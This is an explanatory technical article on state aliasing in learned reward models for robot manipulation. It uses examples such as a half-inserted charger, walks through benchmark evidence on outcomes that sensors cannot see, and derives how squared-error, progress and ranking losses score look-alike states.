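# State aliasing in learned reward models: when correct and incorrect outcomes look the same to the sensors

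## States, observations and learned rewards

State aliasing occurs when two different conditions of the world produce the same sensor readings. Suppose a robot arm with a camera on its wrist has to push a phone charger into a wall socket. In one attempt the charger goes all the way in. In another it stops a few millimetres short and never makes contact. The body of the charger hides the pins both times, so the camera delivers the same image. A person could tell which attempt had worked by pushing on the charger, but a program with only the image has to return the same verdict for both. *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a slightly milder version of this aliasing in real robots.

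Robots increasingly learn from scores produced by programs called learned reward models. If a charger that is plugged in looks the same to the sensors as one that is not, a model that gives the maximum score to the first will also give it to the second.

### The charger task as a decision process

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process (MDP). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states change, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states.

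A state here means everything about the world that matters to the task, including what no sensor shows. For the charger, that includes the angle of every arm joint, how the charger sits in the gripper, how deep the pins are in the slot, and anything that might block them. The actions are motor commands. The rule for change gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters once the present state is known.

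The reward function R attaches a number to each state. In the charger task a natural choice is R(s) = 1 if the charger is fully seated and R(s) = 0 otherwise. This is the true reward: the value the designer would assign if she knew the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … ]

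The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes early reward worth more than late reward.

All of this assumes that the policy can read the state directly, which robots cannot do. Their cameras and joint sensors (proprioception) deliver an observation instead. The observation function O maps each state s to O(s), the observation the sensors deliver when the world is in that state. Adding O and the set of possible observations turns the MDP into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Jeen's O gives a probability for each observation, since a noisy camera can return slightly different images of the same state, but one observation per state is enough to show the problem. The policy now chooses its actions based on the latest observation or on the whole history of observations and actions. It can use that history to compute a belief, which is a probability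 for each state the world might be in.

In a POMDP, the policy loses the direct access to the state that it has in an MDP, but the reward R is still a function of the state s. The robot's reward is therefore defined as if whoever assigns it had perfect knowledge of the socket.

### Who pays out the reward?

A simulator stores the exact state of the simulated world in memory, so one line of code can compare the depth of the charger with the depth of the slot. Roboticists call such information privileged state because it is available in the simulator but not from the robot's sensors. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewarding DINO* that dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress as well as for finishing, often depend on privileged state.

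On a real workbench the variable does not exist. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge direct access to the state to be often unrealistic outside simulation, because the quantities that matter are usually noisy or incomplete, differ from task to task, or have no clean interface through which a program could read them. An engineer could wire up the socket to register contact, but she would need a different instrument for each new task.

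A person can judge success instead. In the plug-insertion task in *Event2Reward* (2026), a real robot has at most 190 steps to seat the plug, and a human operator decides whether it succeeded. This works, but someone has to watch each attempt. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) write in *RoboReward* that reinforcement learning on real robots has mostly relied either on people who label episodes by hand or on hand-written reward functions that are brittle and take a lot of tuning, and they say this is why the method has spread so little. Nearly every robot already has cameras, and the large robot datasets are full of video, so researchers train a network to judge success from the video.

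### What a reward model learns from

A reward model is a learned function r̂(o) that assigns a value to an observation o. Most current models also receive a sentence that names the task, such as "plug in the charger". The training data come in three main kinds. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it uses all three to train one model.

- **Success labels** mark whether the robot has completed the task. In Robometer, every frame of a successful demonstration carries the label 0 except the last, which carries 1. A model that outputs only this judgement is a success detector.
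- **Progress labels** say how much of the task is complete. Frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T, so the halfway frame counts as half done.
- **Preferences** say which of two videos shows the task done better. They are useful for failed attempts, where nobody can easily say what fraction of the task the robot completed, but where a successful attempt is plainly better.

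Liang and colleagues trained their model on more than a million recorded attempts from 21 robot platforms. They also played parts of successful videos backwards to show the model progress being undone. The progress label for a demonstration comes from the frame's position in the video, so it does not measure how deep a plug went.

Krack and colleagues rely on comparisons alone, and their loss function shows how a comparison becomes a score. Take two moments from the same simulated task, and let a be the one with the higher true reward, which the simulator supplies. The model gives them scores r̂(a) and r̂(b), and training tries to make this quantity small:

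log( 1 + exp( −(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) / τ ) )

The penalty shrinks towards zero as the model scores the better moment further above the worse one, and grows if the model ranks them in the wrong order. The constant τ sets how sharply the penalty changes.

A progress score may train a better robot policy than a success label, even for a task like plugging in a charger, which is either in or not in. Lee and colleagues compared the two on three simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) to predict different kinds of reward from video, then trained robot policies on the predictions. Policies trained on the learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on the learned success label did clearly worse. More accurate reward models also led to better policies, with a correlation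 of 0.83. The tasks were few and simulated, but the result helps explain why so many robot reward models now output progress.

Besides training policies with these values, Liang and colleagues used them to learn from stored data, choose which demonstrations to imitate, and detect failures while a robot was running. A wrong value for the half-inserted charger can therefore lead to undeserved reward, a bad example in the next training set, or a missed failure.

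### Exact, near and harmful aliasing

Replacing R(s) with a learned function of images means that the robot's reward in state s is r̂(O(s)). The state reaches the reward model only by way of the sensors. Call the seated charger s₁ and the charger that stopped short s₂. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then

r̂(O(s₁)) = r̂(O(s₂)),

whatever r̂ is. The argument uses nothing about the network except that it is a function. A larger network is still a function, and so is one with ten times the training data. Since the true rewards are 1 and 0, the single value that r̂ gives to both must be off by at least one half for one of them.

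Krack and colleagues acknowledge that their own model has this limitation. An image shows only part of the state, so the reward computed from it is not a function of the state. They use the model's score φ to guide a policy during the task, by adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward whenever the world moves from s to s′. By a well-known theorem, adding a term of this form never changes which policy is best, provided φ is a function of the state. Their φ is a function of an image, so they lose this guarantee. This hardly matters in their simulated tasks, because two cameras usually show the whole scene. A second camera may not help with a charger, which hides its own pins.

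Two states are **exactly aliased** when they produce the same observation, and **nearly aliased** when they produce almost the same one. If the half-inserted charger leaves a shadow one pixel wide, the image contains the answer, and a sharper camera or a better-trained model might detect it, but this is still hard. *Value as Memory* (2026) explains why for policies, under the name "soft aliasing", and the same reasoning applies to rewards. If the model is smooth, meaning that changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times that amount, then two observations a distance ε apart get scores that differ by at most Lε. If the true rewards differ by Δ, and Δ is larger than Lε, then at least one score is wrong by (Δ − Lε)/2 or more. With Δ = 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.02, that is an error of at least 0.4. More training can help by making the model steeper between the two observations,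 which is what learning to detect the shadow amounts to. In exact aliasing ε is zero, so making the model steeper cannot reduce the error.

*IntentVLA* (2026) measured how often similar images call for different actions, using 12 simulated tasks designed to produce such cases. For frames from the ambiguous parts of these tasks, 49.7% of the most similar other frames called for a different action. Because the benchmark targets ambiguous moments, this figure doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary robot work.

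Aliasing is **harmful** only when the aliased states deserve different rewards, that is, when O(s₁) = O(s₂) but R(s₁) ≠ R(s₂). Most aliasing is harmless. *Event2Reward* includes a task in which the robot presses a memory module into a computer's slot, and the attempt counts as a success once the module is fully seated, whether or not the retaining clips have engaged. If the camera cannot see the clips, "seated with clips engaged" and "seated with clips open" are aliased, but this is harmless because both deserve a reward of 1. If the designer then required the clips to engage, the same two states would become harmfully aliased, even though the observations had not changed.

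Some authors use "state aliasing" more broadly. In *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), it occurs when a model's internal representation fails to separate two situations. This may happen because the observation doesn't distinguish them, the model compressed away a relevant detail, or the model failed to take history into account. A better model can retain details that were lost in compression, but not details that were missing from its input.

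### From choosing actions to computing rewards

The idea of state aliasing is older than learned reward models. *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1990) gave the name "perceptual aliasing" to what happens when an agent's internal representation confounds different states of the world. Whitehead and Ballard were studying agents that attend to a few objects at a time. Their longer follow-up article, *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991), describes a block-stacking program that could mark only two things in the scene at once, so different piles of blocks could produce the same 20 bits of input. They wrote that aliasing "can be a blessing or a curse". It makes learning much easier when it lumps together situations that are the same for the purposes of the task.

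Their small example of the curse has eight states in a row, with a reward of 5000 at the far end and nothing anywhere else. The right move is always to step forward. With a discount factor of 0.8, the third state is worth 2048 and the sixth is worth 4000. If the agent receives the same input in both, it learns one blended value, which is too high for the third state and too low for the sixth. From the fourth state, stepping back then appears better than stepping forward, so the agent learns to turn around, even if it started with the best policy.

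In *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, Chrisman (1992) says that aliasing occurs when situations that look the same require different responses. For example, a robot that can see only forwards has to decide whether to back up, and the answer depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. Robotics still uses the term this way. In *MIKASA-Robo-MMM*, Volovikov, Nurtayev and colleagues (2026) define aliasing by states that require different decisions. In one of their tasks, a robot has to reopen whichever of four drawers it closed earlier.

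Two situations can require different actions but deserve the same reward. Chrisman's robot has earned nothing yet in either situation, so a reward model could safely give both the same score. At the end of an episode, outcomes can deserve different rewards even though no actions remain. Once the arm has let go of the phone charger and moved away, the policy has no decisions left, so there is no aliasing under a definition based on actions, but the reward model's score must still depend on whether the charger is in.

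A deeper difference is where the reward comes from. Whitehead and Ballard define reward on the states of the world, so their agent receives its reward of 5000 only at the goal, even though it may not be able to tell which state it is in. This makes the agent's errors detectable. When states that look the same share a value, that value sometimes overestimates the reward the agent goes on to receive. Their algorithm detects these overestimates, lowers the value of the suspect input, and favours views of the scene that are not misleading. It requires a world without randomness and at least one reliable view of every state. Computing the reward from the camera image removes this check. The policy predicts a reward of 1 for the half-inserted charger, the reward model outputs 1, and the prediction error is zero.

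## What manipulation tasks hide from cameras and joint sensors

The half-inserted charger is one of many outcomes that a robot's sensors can miss, and the causes fall into four groups. Contact may happen inside a socket or hole. Something may block the view, or the camera's resolution may be too low. The property that matters may have no visible sign. Finally, the event that matters may have ended without leaving a trace.

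Most of the evidence comes from experiments on policies, not on reward models. These experiments still show which states look alike, because a reward model with the same camera would receive the same images, but they don't show how it would score them. A policy can also fail because it moves badly rather than because two states look alike.

### Contact inside a socket or hole

In the charger task from the ContactBench benchmark, an attempt succeeds if the charger does not noticeably move when pushed further towards the outlet. Xiang and colleagues gave four policies 30 attempts each. Two policies used a wrist camera without touch sensing, and two also used tactile sensors in the fingertips. The best policy, which was camera-only, plugged the charger in 6 times out of 30.

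Most of these failures came from pins that missed their holes, so the low score mainly reflects poor alignment. But in some attempts the policy lined the charger up correctly and then stopped pushing before the pins were fully in. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the wrist view, which can leave it unclear whether the charger is fully inserted. The people who recorded the demonstrations had the same view, but they held the gripper and could feel for the holes. The force needed is also hidden. The benchmark's 3D-printed outlets require between 8 and 29 newtons, so a push that seats the charger in a loose outlet may leave it short in a tight one.

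A peg hidden inside its hole is a problem for success checks as well as policies. Shirasaka, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation*, split insertion into stages and had the robot check the result of each. While the peg is in view, a simple program finds it by colour, compares its position with that of the hole, and measures its tilt. Once the peg enters the hole, too little of it is visible for this program to measure. For the last stage, the robot therefore gives a vision-language model the camera image, a picture of the goal and written criteria for success. The robot also checks whether the arm is within a millimetre of its target pose.

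The vision-language model may interpret the image better, but it cannot locate a peg tip that the image doesn't show. The arm's height also indicates the peg's depth, provided the hole is always at the same height and the peg hasn't slipped in the gripper. This inference is weaker for the robot in these experiments because its wrist has springs, which can compress while the peg stays where it is. The system stops the motion if they compress too far. The system completed 83% of insertions in simulation, but that figure measures its overall performance, including retries, not the accuracy of the success check.

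Force readings can be ambiguous too. In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose AI model, usually GPT-6 Astra, controls a robot arm using camera images, force readings and, on one of the two robots, touch sensors. One HDMI socket in the paper has a second metal edge deep inside the opening, where no camera can see it. A plug that goes in slightly off centre catches on this edge about halfway. The force then rises to its limit and the plug stops moving, just as they would if the plug were fully inserted. Sometimes the image shows the difference, because some of the plug's metal is still visible outside the socket. When the robot's large fingertips block the view, neither the force nor the image distinguishes the two cases.

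### Blocked views and too few pixels

Some differences between correct and incorrect outcomes are visible on the surface, but the robot's camera is too coarse to record them or its view is blocked. Shan and colleagues tested their agent on 15 types of connector, with ten attempts at each. They counted an insertion as successful only if the connector reached its mechanical limit, not if it merely looked seated in the camera image. The agent succeeded in 136 of the 150 attempts. It inserted the five easiest connectors every time, but the five hardest, which fit very tightly or look very small, only 78% of the time.

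Three of the ten Micro USB attempts failed. The plug takes up only a few pixels in the cameras' 640 by 480 images, which are too blurry for the agent to tell whether the plug is resting on the right surface or has jammed. The gripper's fingers can also hide so small a plug from the other cameras. Some of the 14 failures were caused by plugs slipping in the gripper and interruptions to the AI service, so 14 is not a count of aliased states.

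Low resolution usually causes near aliasing, so a closer camera or more training might help distinguish the jammed plug from the correctly placed one. Neither helps with the hidden edge in the HDMI socket as long as the plug looks the same from outside.

The robot's fingers often block the camera's view because they surround the object when the outcome is decided. In one ContactBench task, the robot must take a single chopstick out of a crowded bin. The camera-only policies often grasped several, and Xiang and colleagues report that these policies could not detect how many were between the fingers. In this task, the ambiguity may last only until the robot puts the chopsticks down on the table, where the camera can show how many there are.

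Show-Harness, another agent in the *Contact Harness* experiments, comes closer to testing a success detector because it had to decide for itself when the task was finished. It worked from images, without force or touch readings. According to Shan and colleagues, it often judged the task complete too early, since images rarely show whether a plug is seated, a wiping pad is pressing on the table, or a pen is touching the board. It could also move only in one-centimetre steps, which they consider the more serious handicap. Its low success rate therefore doesn't measure how often it misjudged the outcome.

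### Properties with no visible sign

Camera images can show an object in full view without revealing a property the robot needs to know, such as hardness. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot, first with ordinary camera images and then with added images from touch sensors in the robot's fingers. The model sorted objects by hardness correctly in 7 of 10 scenes without the touch images and 9 of 10 with them.

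Two extra successes are weak evidence, but one recorded attempt shows how touch can help. After lifting the object, the model loosened its grip slightly, detected that the object was slipping, and tightened again. It then matched the sharp edge in the touch image to the hard object in its demonstrations. A photograph of the object at rest would not have contained this information. Yang and colleagues were testing a policy, but a reward model checking the sorting from such a photograph would lack the same information.

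Grip firmness is also hard to see. Fingers can be in almost the same position whether they hold a test tube securely or barely touch it. Dogan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Touch*, describe contact as "visually hidden at the moments it matters most". They measured it with cheap magnetic sensors and drew the readings as arrows on the camera images that a policy received. In one task, a real robot had to pick up a test tube and insert it into a slot. Without the arrows, the policy picked up the tube in 5 of 30 attempts and never inserted it. With them, it picked up the tube 24 times and inserted it 16 times.

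Only part of this improvement came from information about contact. In another condition, Dogan and colleagues drew markers that showed where the fingers were but nothing about what they touched. This alone raised the results to 21 pick-ups and 7 insertions. The contact readings can therefore account for the rise from 7 insertions to 16, but for little of the improvement in pick-ups. These results are again for a policy. A reward model that only had to judge whether the tube ended up in the slot might do well without any measure of grip.

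Transparent materials can also hide a visible property, because the background shows through them. In an image, a clean glass of still water may differ from an empty one by little more than a faint distortion. If the task is to fill the glass, the image may contain little else to distinguish success from failure.

### Events that leave no trace

In a ContactBench task, the robot tightens a screw with an Allen key. The key visibly tilts in the gripper when the screw becomes tight, but after that, a tight screw and a loose one look the same. The two camera-only policies had no memory of the stages they had completed, and they tended to lift the key, put it back and turn it again after the screw was tight. A reward model that received only the last image would also have missed the tilt.

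The tight screw still differs physically from the loose one. The benchmark's success test is to apply a small force and check whether the screw turns. Similarly, a bowl of soup may look the same whether or not a robot has heated it, but a thermometer would show the difference until the soup cools.

Other events leave no difference to measure. Suppose a robot has to shake a bottle three times and put it back. The bottle can end up in the same place and condition after two shakes as after three, so a better sensor pointed at it would not help. The count has to come from a record of what happened. If the reward depends on the count, the count is part of the state, even though it describes the past.

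Several recent benchmarks for robot policies include tasks of this kind:

- *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026) groups its tasks by what the robot has to remember: how often it has repeated an action, what an object looked like earlier, or which stage of the job it has reached.
- *MemoryVAM* (2026) includes tests on real robots at moments when the current image fits several possible histories. Its policy with memory succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, while the success of a policy without memory collapsed when the image did not show how far the task had progressed.
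- *RMBench* (2026) rates a task by the smallest number of past observations that an optimal policy has to keep. Its examples of what hides progress include blocked views and effects that appear only after a delay.

All of these measure policies, and they test ambiguity about the next action, as the benchmark from *IntentVLA* does. Ambiguity affects rewards most directly when a model estimates progress. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, rinses it, and puts it back where it was. If the cup looks the same afterwards, the first and last frames of the video may be almost identical. Progress labels based on frame position would be nearly 0 for the first frame and 1 for the last, but a model that scores single frames has to give both nearly the same score.

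### False successes in two simulated tasks

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measures how often a detector would catch false successes, which are attempts that a robot records as successful although the task went wrong. These are especially harmful in training data because a policy learns to imitate them and a reward model learns to score them highly.

Bedi used two simulated tasks for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, which has to transfer a cube in one and insert a peg in the other. A scripted controller performed the motions while Bedi varied the object's position, angle and surface friction, so some attempts failed for physical reasons. If Bedi had instead changed the labels of successful attempts, a detector could have learned the rule for changing labels rather than the signs of a failure.

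Each attempt received two labels. The first was the robot's own success label, which came from a simple check on joint data. The second came from privileged state, the simulator's record of where the object was relative to its target. Bedi kept only the attempts that the robot had labeled as successes, 500 per task, and trained detectors to find the false ones. The detectors never had access to the privileged state.

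One detector used the speeds of the twelve arm joints over the whole attempt, summarised in 39 numbers. The other used only the object's horizontal and vertical position in the final camera image and the number of pixels it covered. Both were collections of decision trees, a standard and fairly simple kind of classifier. Because both detectors judged whether the task had succeeded, this study is more direct evidence about learned rewards than the experiments on policies.

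| | Cube transfer | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged as successes | 500 | 500 |
| False successes among them | 238 (47.6%) | 159 (31.8%) |
| False successes caught from joint data | 97% | 65% |
| False successes caught from the final image | 99% | 94% |
| True successes accepted from joint data | 97% | 81% |
| True successes accepted from the final image | 99% | 99% |

The last four rows come from 150 attempts per task that Bedi had kept out of training. For cube transfer, the percentages work out to 69 and 70 of 71 false successes, a difference of one attempt. For peg insertion, they work out to 31 of 48 for joint data and 45 of 48 for the image. Given sampling error with 48 cases, the true rates could be anywhere from about 50% to 77% for joint data and from about 83% to 98% for the image. These ranges don't overlap, so the image's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

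The joint data probably look better here than on a real robot, and Bedi calls the 97% and 65% optimistic upper bounds. One reason is that the simulated sensors have no noise. In the first 100 time steps of cube transfer, the joint-speed measure averaged 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. A gap of 0.001 can separate the two groups only because the values within each group vary by about 0.001. If sensor noise added a spread of 0.01, the gap would shrink from about one standard deviation to a tenth of one, and the measure would be nearly useless.

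Another reason is that the scripted controller has access to the peg's true position and steers towards it. When Bedi moved the peg, the arm took a different path, and some paths ended in failure more often than others. The detector could therefore partly predict the outcome from how the attempt began, without any sign of how it ended. A learned policy without access to the peg's position would move differently, so the 65% might not hold for it.

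Another explanation for the 97% on cube transfer is that a dropped or misplaced cube changes the weight on the arm, and therefore how the joints move. Bedi regards these cases as ordinary failures that the robot's loose check mislabelled, not truly silent ones. But the two groups already differed about as much in the first 100 steps as in the next 100, which suggests that the cube's starting position may have affected the joint speeds here too.

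The 94% for peg insertion also needs careful interpretation, because the only failures were unseated pegs near the socket, which the peg's position and size in the image usually revealed. A peg in the right hole but a few millimetres short would change those measurements much less, and might not change them at all if the visible part looked the same. The study therefore shows that a camera can catch a misplaced peg that joint data miss, but not that it can catch the half-inserted charger.

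Bedi ran the study with a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The study covered two tasks with one or two kinds of failure each, which is too few to show how common silent failures are in robot work. The 47.6% and 31.8% figures depend on how far Bedi moved the objects and how lenient the robot's check was, so they are not estimates of how often real robots misreport success. Bedi also tried adding force readings to the joint data and found no measurable improvement, but left the figures out of the paper.

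### Aliasing depends on the task and the sensors together

In Bedi's peg task, many failures that were hard to detect from joint speeds were easy to detect from an image. Harmful aliasing depends on the sensors as well as the task. The sensors determine which states look alike, and the task determines which states deserve different rewards, so changing either can create or remove harmful aliasing.

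Yang and colleagues found that a camera was enough for several tasks that were supposed to need touch. With camera images and no touch sensors, GPT-6 Astra scored 10 out of 10 on each of three tasks that involved telling surfaces apart. Its notes referred to ridges and textures visible in the images, some of them easy for a person to overlook.

Even weight can become visible when an object moves. In three scenes of a weight-sorting task, the model, using only camera images, loosened its grip, watched the object slip, and sorted it correctly. With touch sensors added in the same three scenes, it misread weak signals in the touch images and sorted heavy objects as light. Over all ten scenes, it scored 5 without touch and 4 with it, so the task was not easy for this model with either set of sensors.

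The number of cameras may also affect how much touch helps. Yang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. Touch raised the average success rate by 17.5 percentage points in one set, where most tasks had a single fixed camera, and by only 1.2 points in the other, where every task also had a camera on the wrist. They suggest that the extra camera view left less information for touch to add. However, the two sets contain different tasks, so the difference could also come from the tasks themselves.

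The definition of success can matter as much as the physical set-up. ContactBench includes three identical-looking doors whose knobs must turn by 60, 72 or 80 degrees before the latch opens. After training only on the 60-degree door, camera-only policies succeeded about half as often on the 72-degree door and almost never on the 80-degree door, because they kept turning the knob by roughly the same amount. The hidden latch makes it hard to choose an action, but a reward model could still judge the result from an image, because success only requires the door to be visibly open, by at least five degrees.

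A simulated wiping task from *Contact Harness* has the opposite problem. The robot has to wipe 100 marks off a table, and each mark disappears at a light touch. When Shan and colleagues removed the agent's written instructions, including the advice to press down, it still wiped off every mark in all ten attempts, with a force of only 2 to 4 newtons. That is a score of 10 out of 10 if success means a clean table. Their stricter standard also required at least 80 of the marks to come off at a force of 5 newtons or more, and none of the ten attempts met it, even though the final image showed a clean table.

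## What value training assigns to look-alike states

In the wiping task, a photograph of the clean table shows that the marks are gone, but not how hard the robot pressed. If the task requires firm pressure, a reward model that receives only this photograph must still give a firm wipe and a light one the same score. That score depends on the training data and the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes.

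### One observation, one score

Two exactly aliased states s₁ and s₂ get the same score v, because the model computes it from the observation alone. Its two errors then add up to at least the difference between the true rewards:

|R(s₁) − v| + |R(s₂) − v| ≥ |R(s₁) − R(s₂)|

This is the triangle inequality, which implies that a number cannot be close to two numbers that are far apart. For the seated and half-inserted chargers, the right-hand side is 1, so the average error over the two states is at least one half. Scoring both states 1, both 0 or both 0.5 gives an average error of exactly one half.

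Adding randomness to the model does not help, because the random scores would have the same distribution in both states.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound for estimates of task progress in *ProgressCompass* and extend it to a whole task. If an estimator receives only the instruction and the current frame, its average error has a minimum that depends on how often look-alike frames occur and how far apart they are in progress. One of their tasks is to press a button eight times. Neighbouring presses are an eighth of the task apart, so confusing two of them need not produce an average error above a sixteenth. Confusing the first press with the last produces an average error of at least seven sixteenths.

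### When the sensors are noisy

A noisy camera can return different images of the same state, and the same image for different states. Let P₁(o) be the probability of observation o in state s₁, and P₂(o) its probability in s₂. The total variation distance measures how far apart these two distributions are:

TV = ½ Σ |P₁(o) − P₂(o)|

The sum runs over all possible observations. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no observation can occur in both states. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the average scores in the two states can differ by at most TV:

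E₁[r̂] − E₂[r̂] = Σ r̂(o) (P₁(o) − P₂(o)) ≤ TV

This holds because the sum is largest when every observation that is more likely in s₁ gets a score of 1 and all others get 0. The sum is then the total amount by which P₁ exceeds P₂ on those observations, which equals TV because both distributions add up to 1. Swapping the two states gives the same limit in the other direction.

A similar argument limits success detectors. If both states are equally likely beforehand, the best strategy is to pick the state in which the observation is more probable. This is correct with probability

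½ Σ max(P₁(o), P₂(o)) = (1 + TV)/2.

Suppose a half-inserted charger casts a shadow that shows up in 30% of its images, while a seated charger never casts one. Then TV is 0.3. The best any network can do from one such image is to label the charger "not seated" if there is a shadow and "seated" otherwise. This is correct for all the seated chargers and 30% of the half-inserted ones, or 65% overall, which matches the formula.

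The first inequality also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector accepts good outcomes more often than bad ones, TV is at least the difference between the two acceptance rates. In Bedi's peg-insertion study, the detector that used joint data accepted 81% of the true successes and 35% of the false ones, so TV was at least about 0.46. The detector that used the final image accepted 99% and 6%, so TV was at least about 0.93. These estimates come from a small simulated test set, but they quantify how much more the image revealed than the joint data.

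Near aliasing differs from noise because a small difference between images can still be perfectly reliable. If a faint shadow appears in every image of a half-inserted charger and in no image of a seated one, the total variation distance (TV) between the two image distributions is 1. The bound then allows a perfect detector, although training may fail to find it.

### The average of the training data

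Many reward models learn by squared error: training minimises the average of (r̂(o) − R)². Consider all the training attempts that produced one particular observation o, and let v be the score the model gives it. The average squared error on these attempts splits into two parts:

E[(v − R)² | o] = (v − E[R | o])² + Var(R | o)

Only the first part depends on v, and it is zero when v = E[R | o], the average true reward among those attempts. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training brings v close to this average. The second part is the variance of the attempts' rewards. Averaged over all observations, it becomes E[Var(R | o)], an error that no model limited to these observations can remove.

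*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this result holds whenever information that affects the training labels is missing from the model's input, and calls the missing information hidden context. For the charger, this is the depth of the pins.

Suppose 90% of the training images of a flush-looking charger show one that is fully seated, with reward 1, and 10% show one that stopped short, with reward 0. The model learns to score them all 0.9. The error left over is

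0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for success labels, also has its minimum at 0.9. Absolute error has its minimum at the median label, which is 1. A success detector trained with any of these losses will accept all the half-inserted chargers if it accepts every score above 0.5.

The 0.9 score is well calibrated, because nine in ten flush-looking chargers like those in the training data are seated. However, it doesn't distinguish the seated chargers from the unseated ones.

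The policy that collected the data determines what proportion of the flush-looking chargers are actually seated. A policy that pushes hard might seat 99% of the chargers that end up looking flush, while one that pushes gently might seat only 20%. Even with the same camera and network, the learned scores would be 0.99 and 0.2. The table shows how the error changes with this proportion. The last column gives the error on new attempts if half of the flush-looking chargers have stopped short.

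| Seated chargers in training data | Score for both states | Squared error on similar data | Squared error if half have stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

As the share of successes in the data grows, the score approaches 1 and the measured error falls to zero, even though the model is no better at recognising a half-inserted charger. A test set drawn from the same successful attempts would not reveal this. The error appears only when the mix of outcomes changes, for example because a different policy now controls the robot.

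Robot datasets are often this one-sided. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 3,156 recorded attempts specifically to include mistakes. Something goes wrong in 263 of them, but the robot always recovers, and all 3,156 attempts end in success. If a failed attempt could end with the same view as a successful one, a model trained only on these recordings would score that view close to 1, because the average would include no failures.

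The calculation assumes that the training labels reflect the true state, as they do when a simulator supplies them. If people label the attempts from the same images, the labels can be wrong.

### Progress labels based on elapsed time

Progress rewards average look-alike states too. Suppose a robot carries a cup to the sink and back, and passes the same spot when 20% and 80% of the time has elapsed. If the camera view is the same both times and occurs equally often with each label, squared-error training gives it a score of

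½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5.

The model scores this view 0.5, a label that none of its frames had. The score is 0.3 too high on the way out and 0.3 too low on the way back. A monitoring program could mistake the low score on the way back for lost progress and stop a robot that was working correctly.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid such in-between values by having their model predict a probability for each of 201 progress levels. For the cup, an ideal version would put half the probability at 0.2 and half at 0.8. Unlike a single value of 0.5, this distribution shows the ambiguity, but it doesn't resolve it because the model still predicts the same distribution for both frames.

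Wang and colleagues reduce the distribution to a single number by choosing the peak closest to the previous estimate, which brings in information from earlier frames. They compared this rule with taking the median, using the same trained network for both. In a task where a robot scans and stores medicine bottles, 25 of the 120 test attempts contained mistakes, and the average estimation error was 0.033 with the peak rule and 0.060 with the median. In a parcel-handling task, where only one of 196 test attempts contained a mistake, both rules had an average error of about 0.011. The peak rule therefore seems to help mainly when an attempt departs from the usual sequence, though two tasks on one type of robot are limited evidence.

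Averaging can also help. Two people may demonstrate the same task at different speeds, so that the same stage is labeled 0.35 in one recording and 0.45 in the other. *UR-VC* (2026) treats elapsed time as a noisy measure of progress and corrects it by combining the labels of similar frames from different recordings. In demonstrations of a flatten-and-fold task, 98% of the frames had at least one close match in another recording. Visual similarity alone is not enough to tell whether matching frames show the same stage. Averaging removes differences in timing if they do, but would produce a misleading value like the cup's 0.5 if they don't.

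### What ranking losses do with aliased pairs

The ranking loss that Krack and colleagues use depends only on the difference between two scores. If both states in a pair produce the same observation, that difference is always zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Any change to the network changes both scores equally, so the pair has no effect on training, even though the model fails to rank the better state higher.

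Comparisons with other observations determine the score that the two states share. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, for this type of loss, the learned scores rank alternatives by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data in which every pair of alternatives is equally likely to come up. The Borda count, which comes from voting theory, is here the average probability that an alternative wins a comparison with another one, regardless of how much it wins by.

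As a result, ranking and squared error can disagree about an aliased observation. Suppose a crooked push can fold the charger's pins against the outlet, which ruins the charger but leaves it looking flush. The designer assigns a reward of 1 to a seated charger, 0 to a ruined one, and 0.7 to one that is lined up and ready to push. In the training data, 60% of the flush-looking chargers are seated and 40% are ruined.

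Squared-error training scores the flush view 0.6, below the 0.7 for a charger that is only lined up. In comparisons between the two, however, the flush charger wins 60% of the time, though its wins are smaller than its losses. If these were the only two views, a ranking loss would place the flush view higher because it wins more often. The gap would be τ × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4τ, where τ is the constant that sets the sharpness of the loss.

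More comparisons would not necessarily correct this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average rewards from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which of two outcomes was better, but not by how much.

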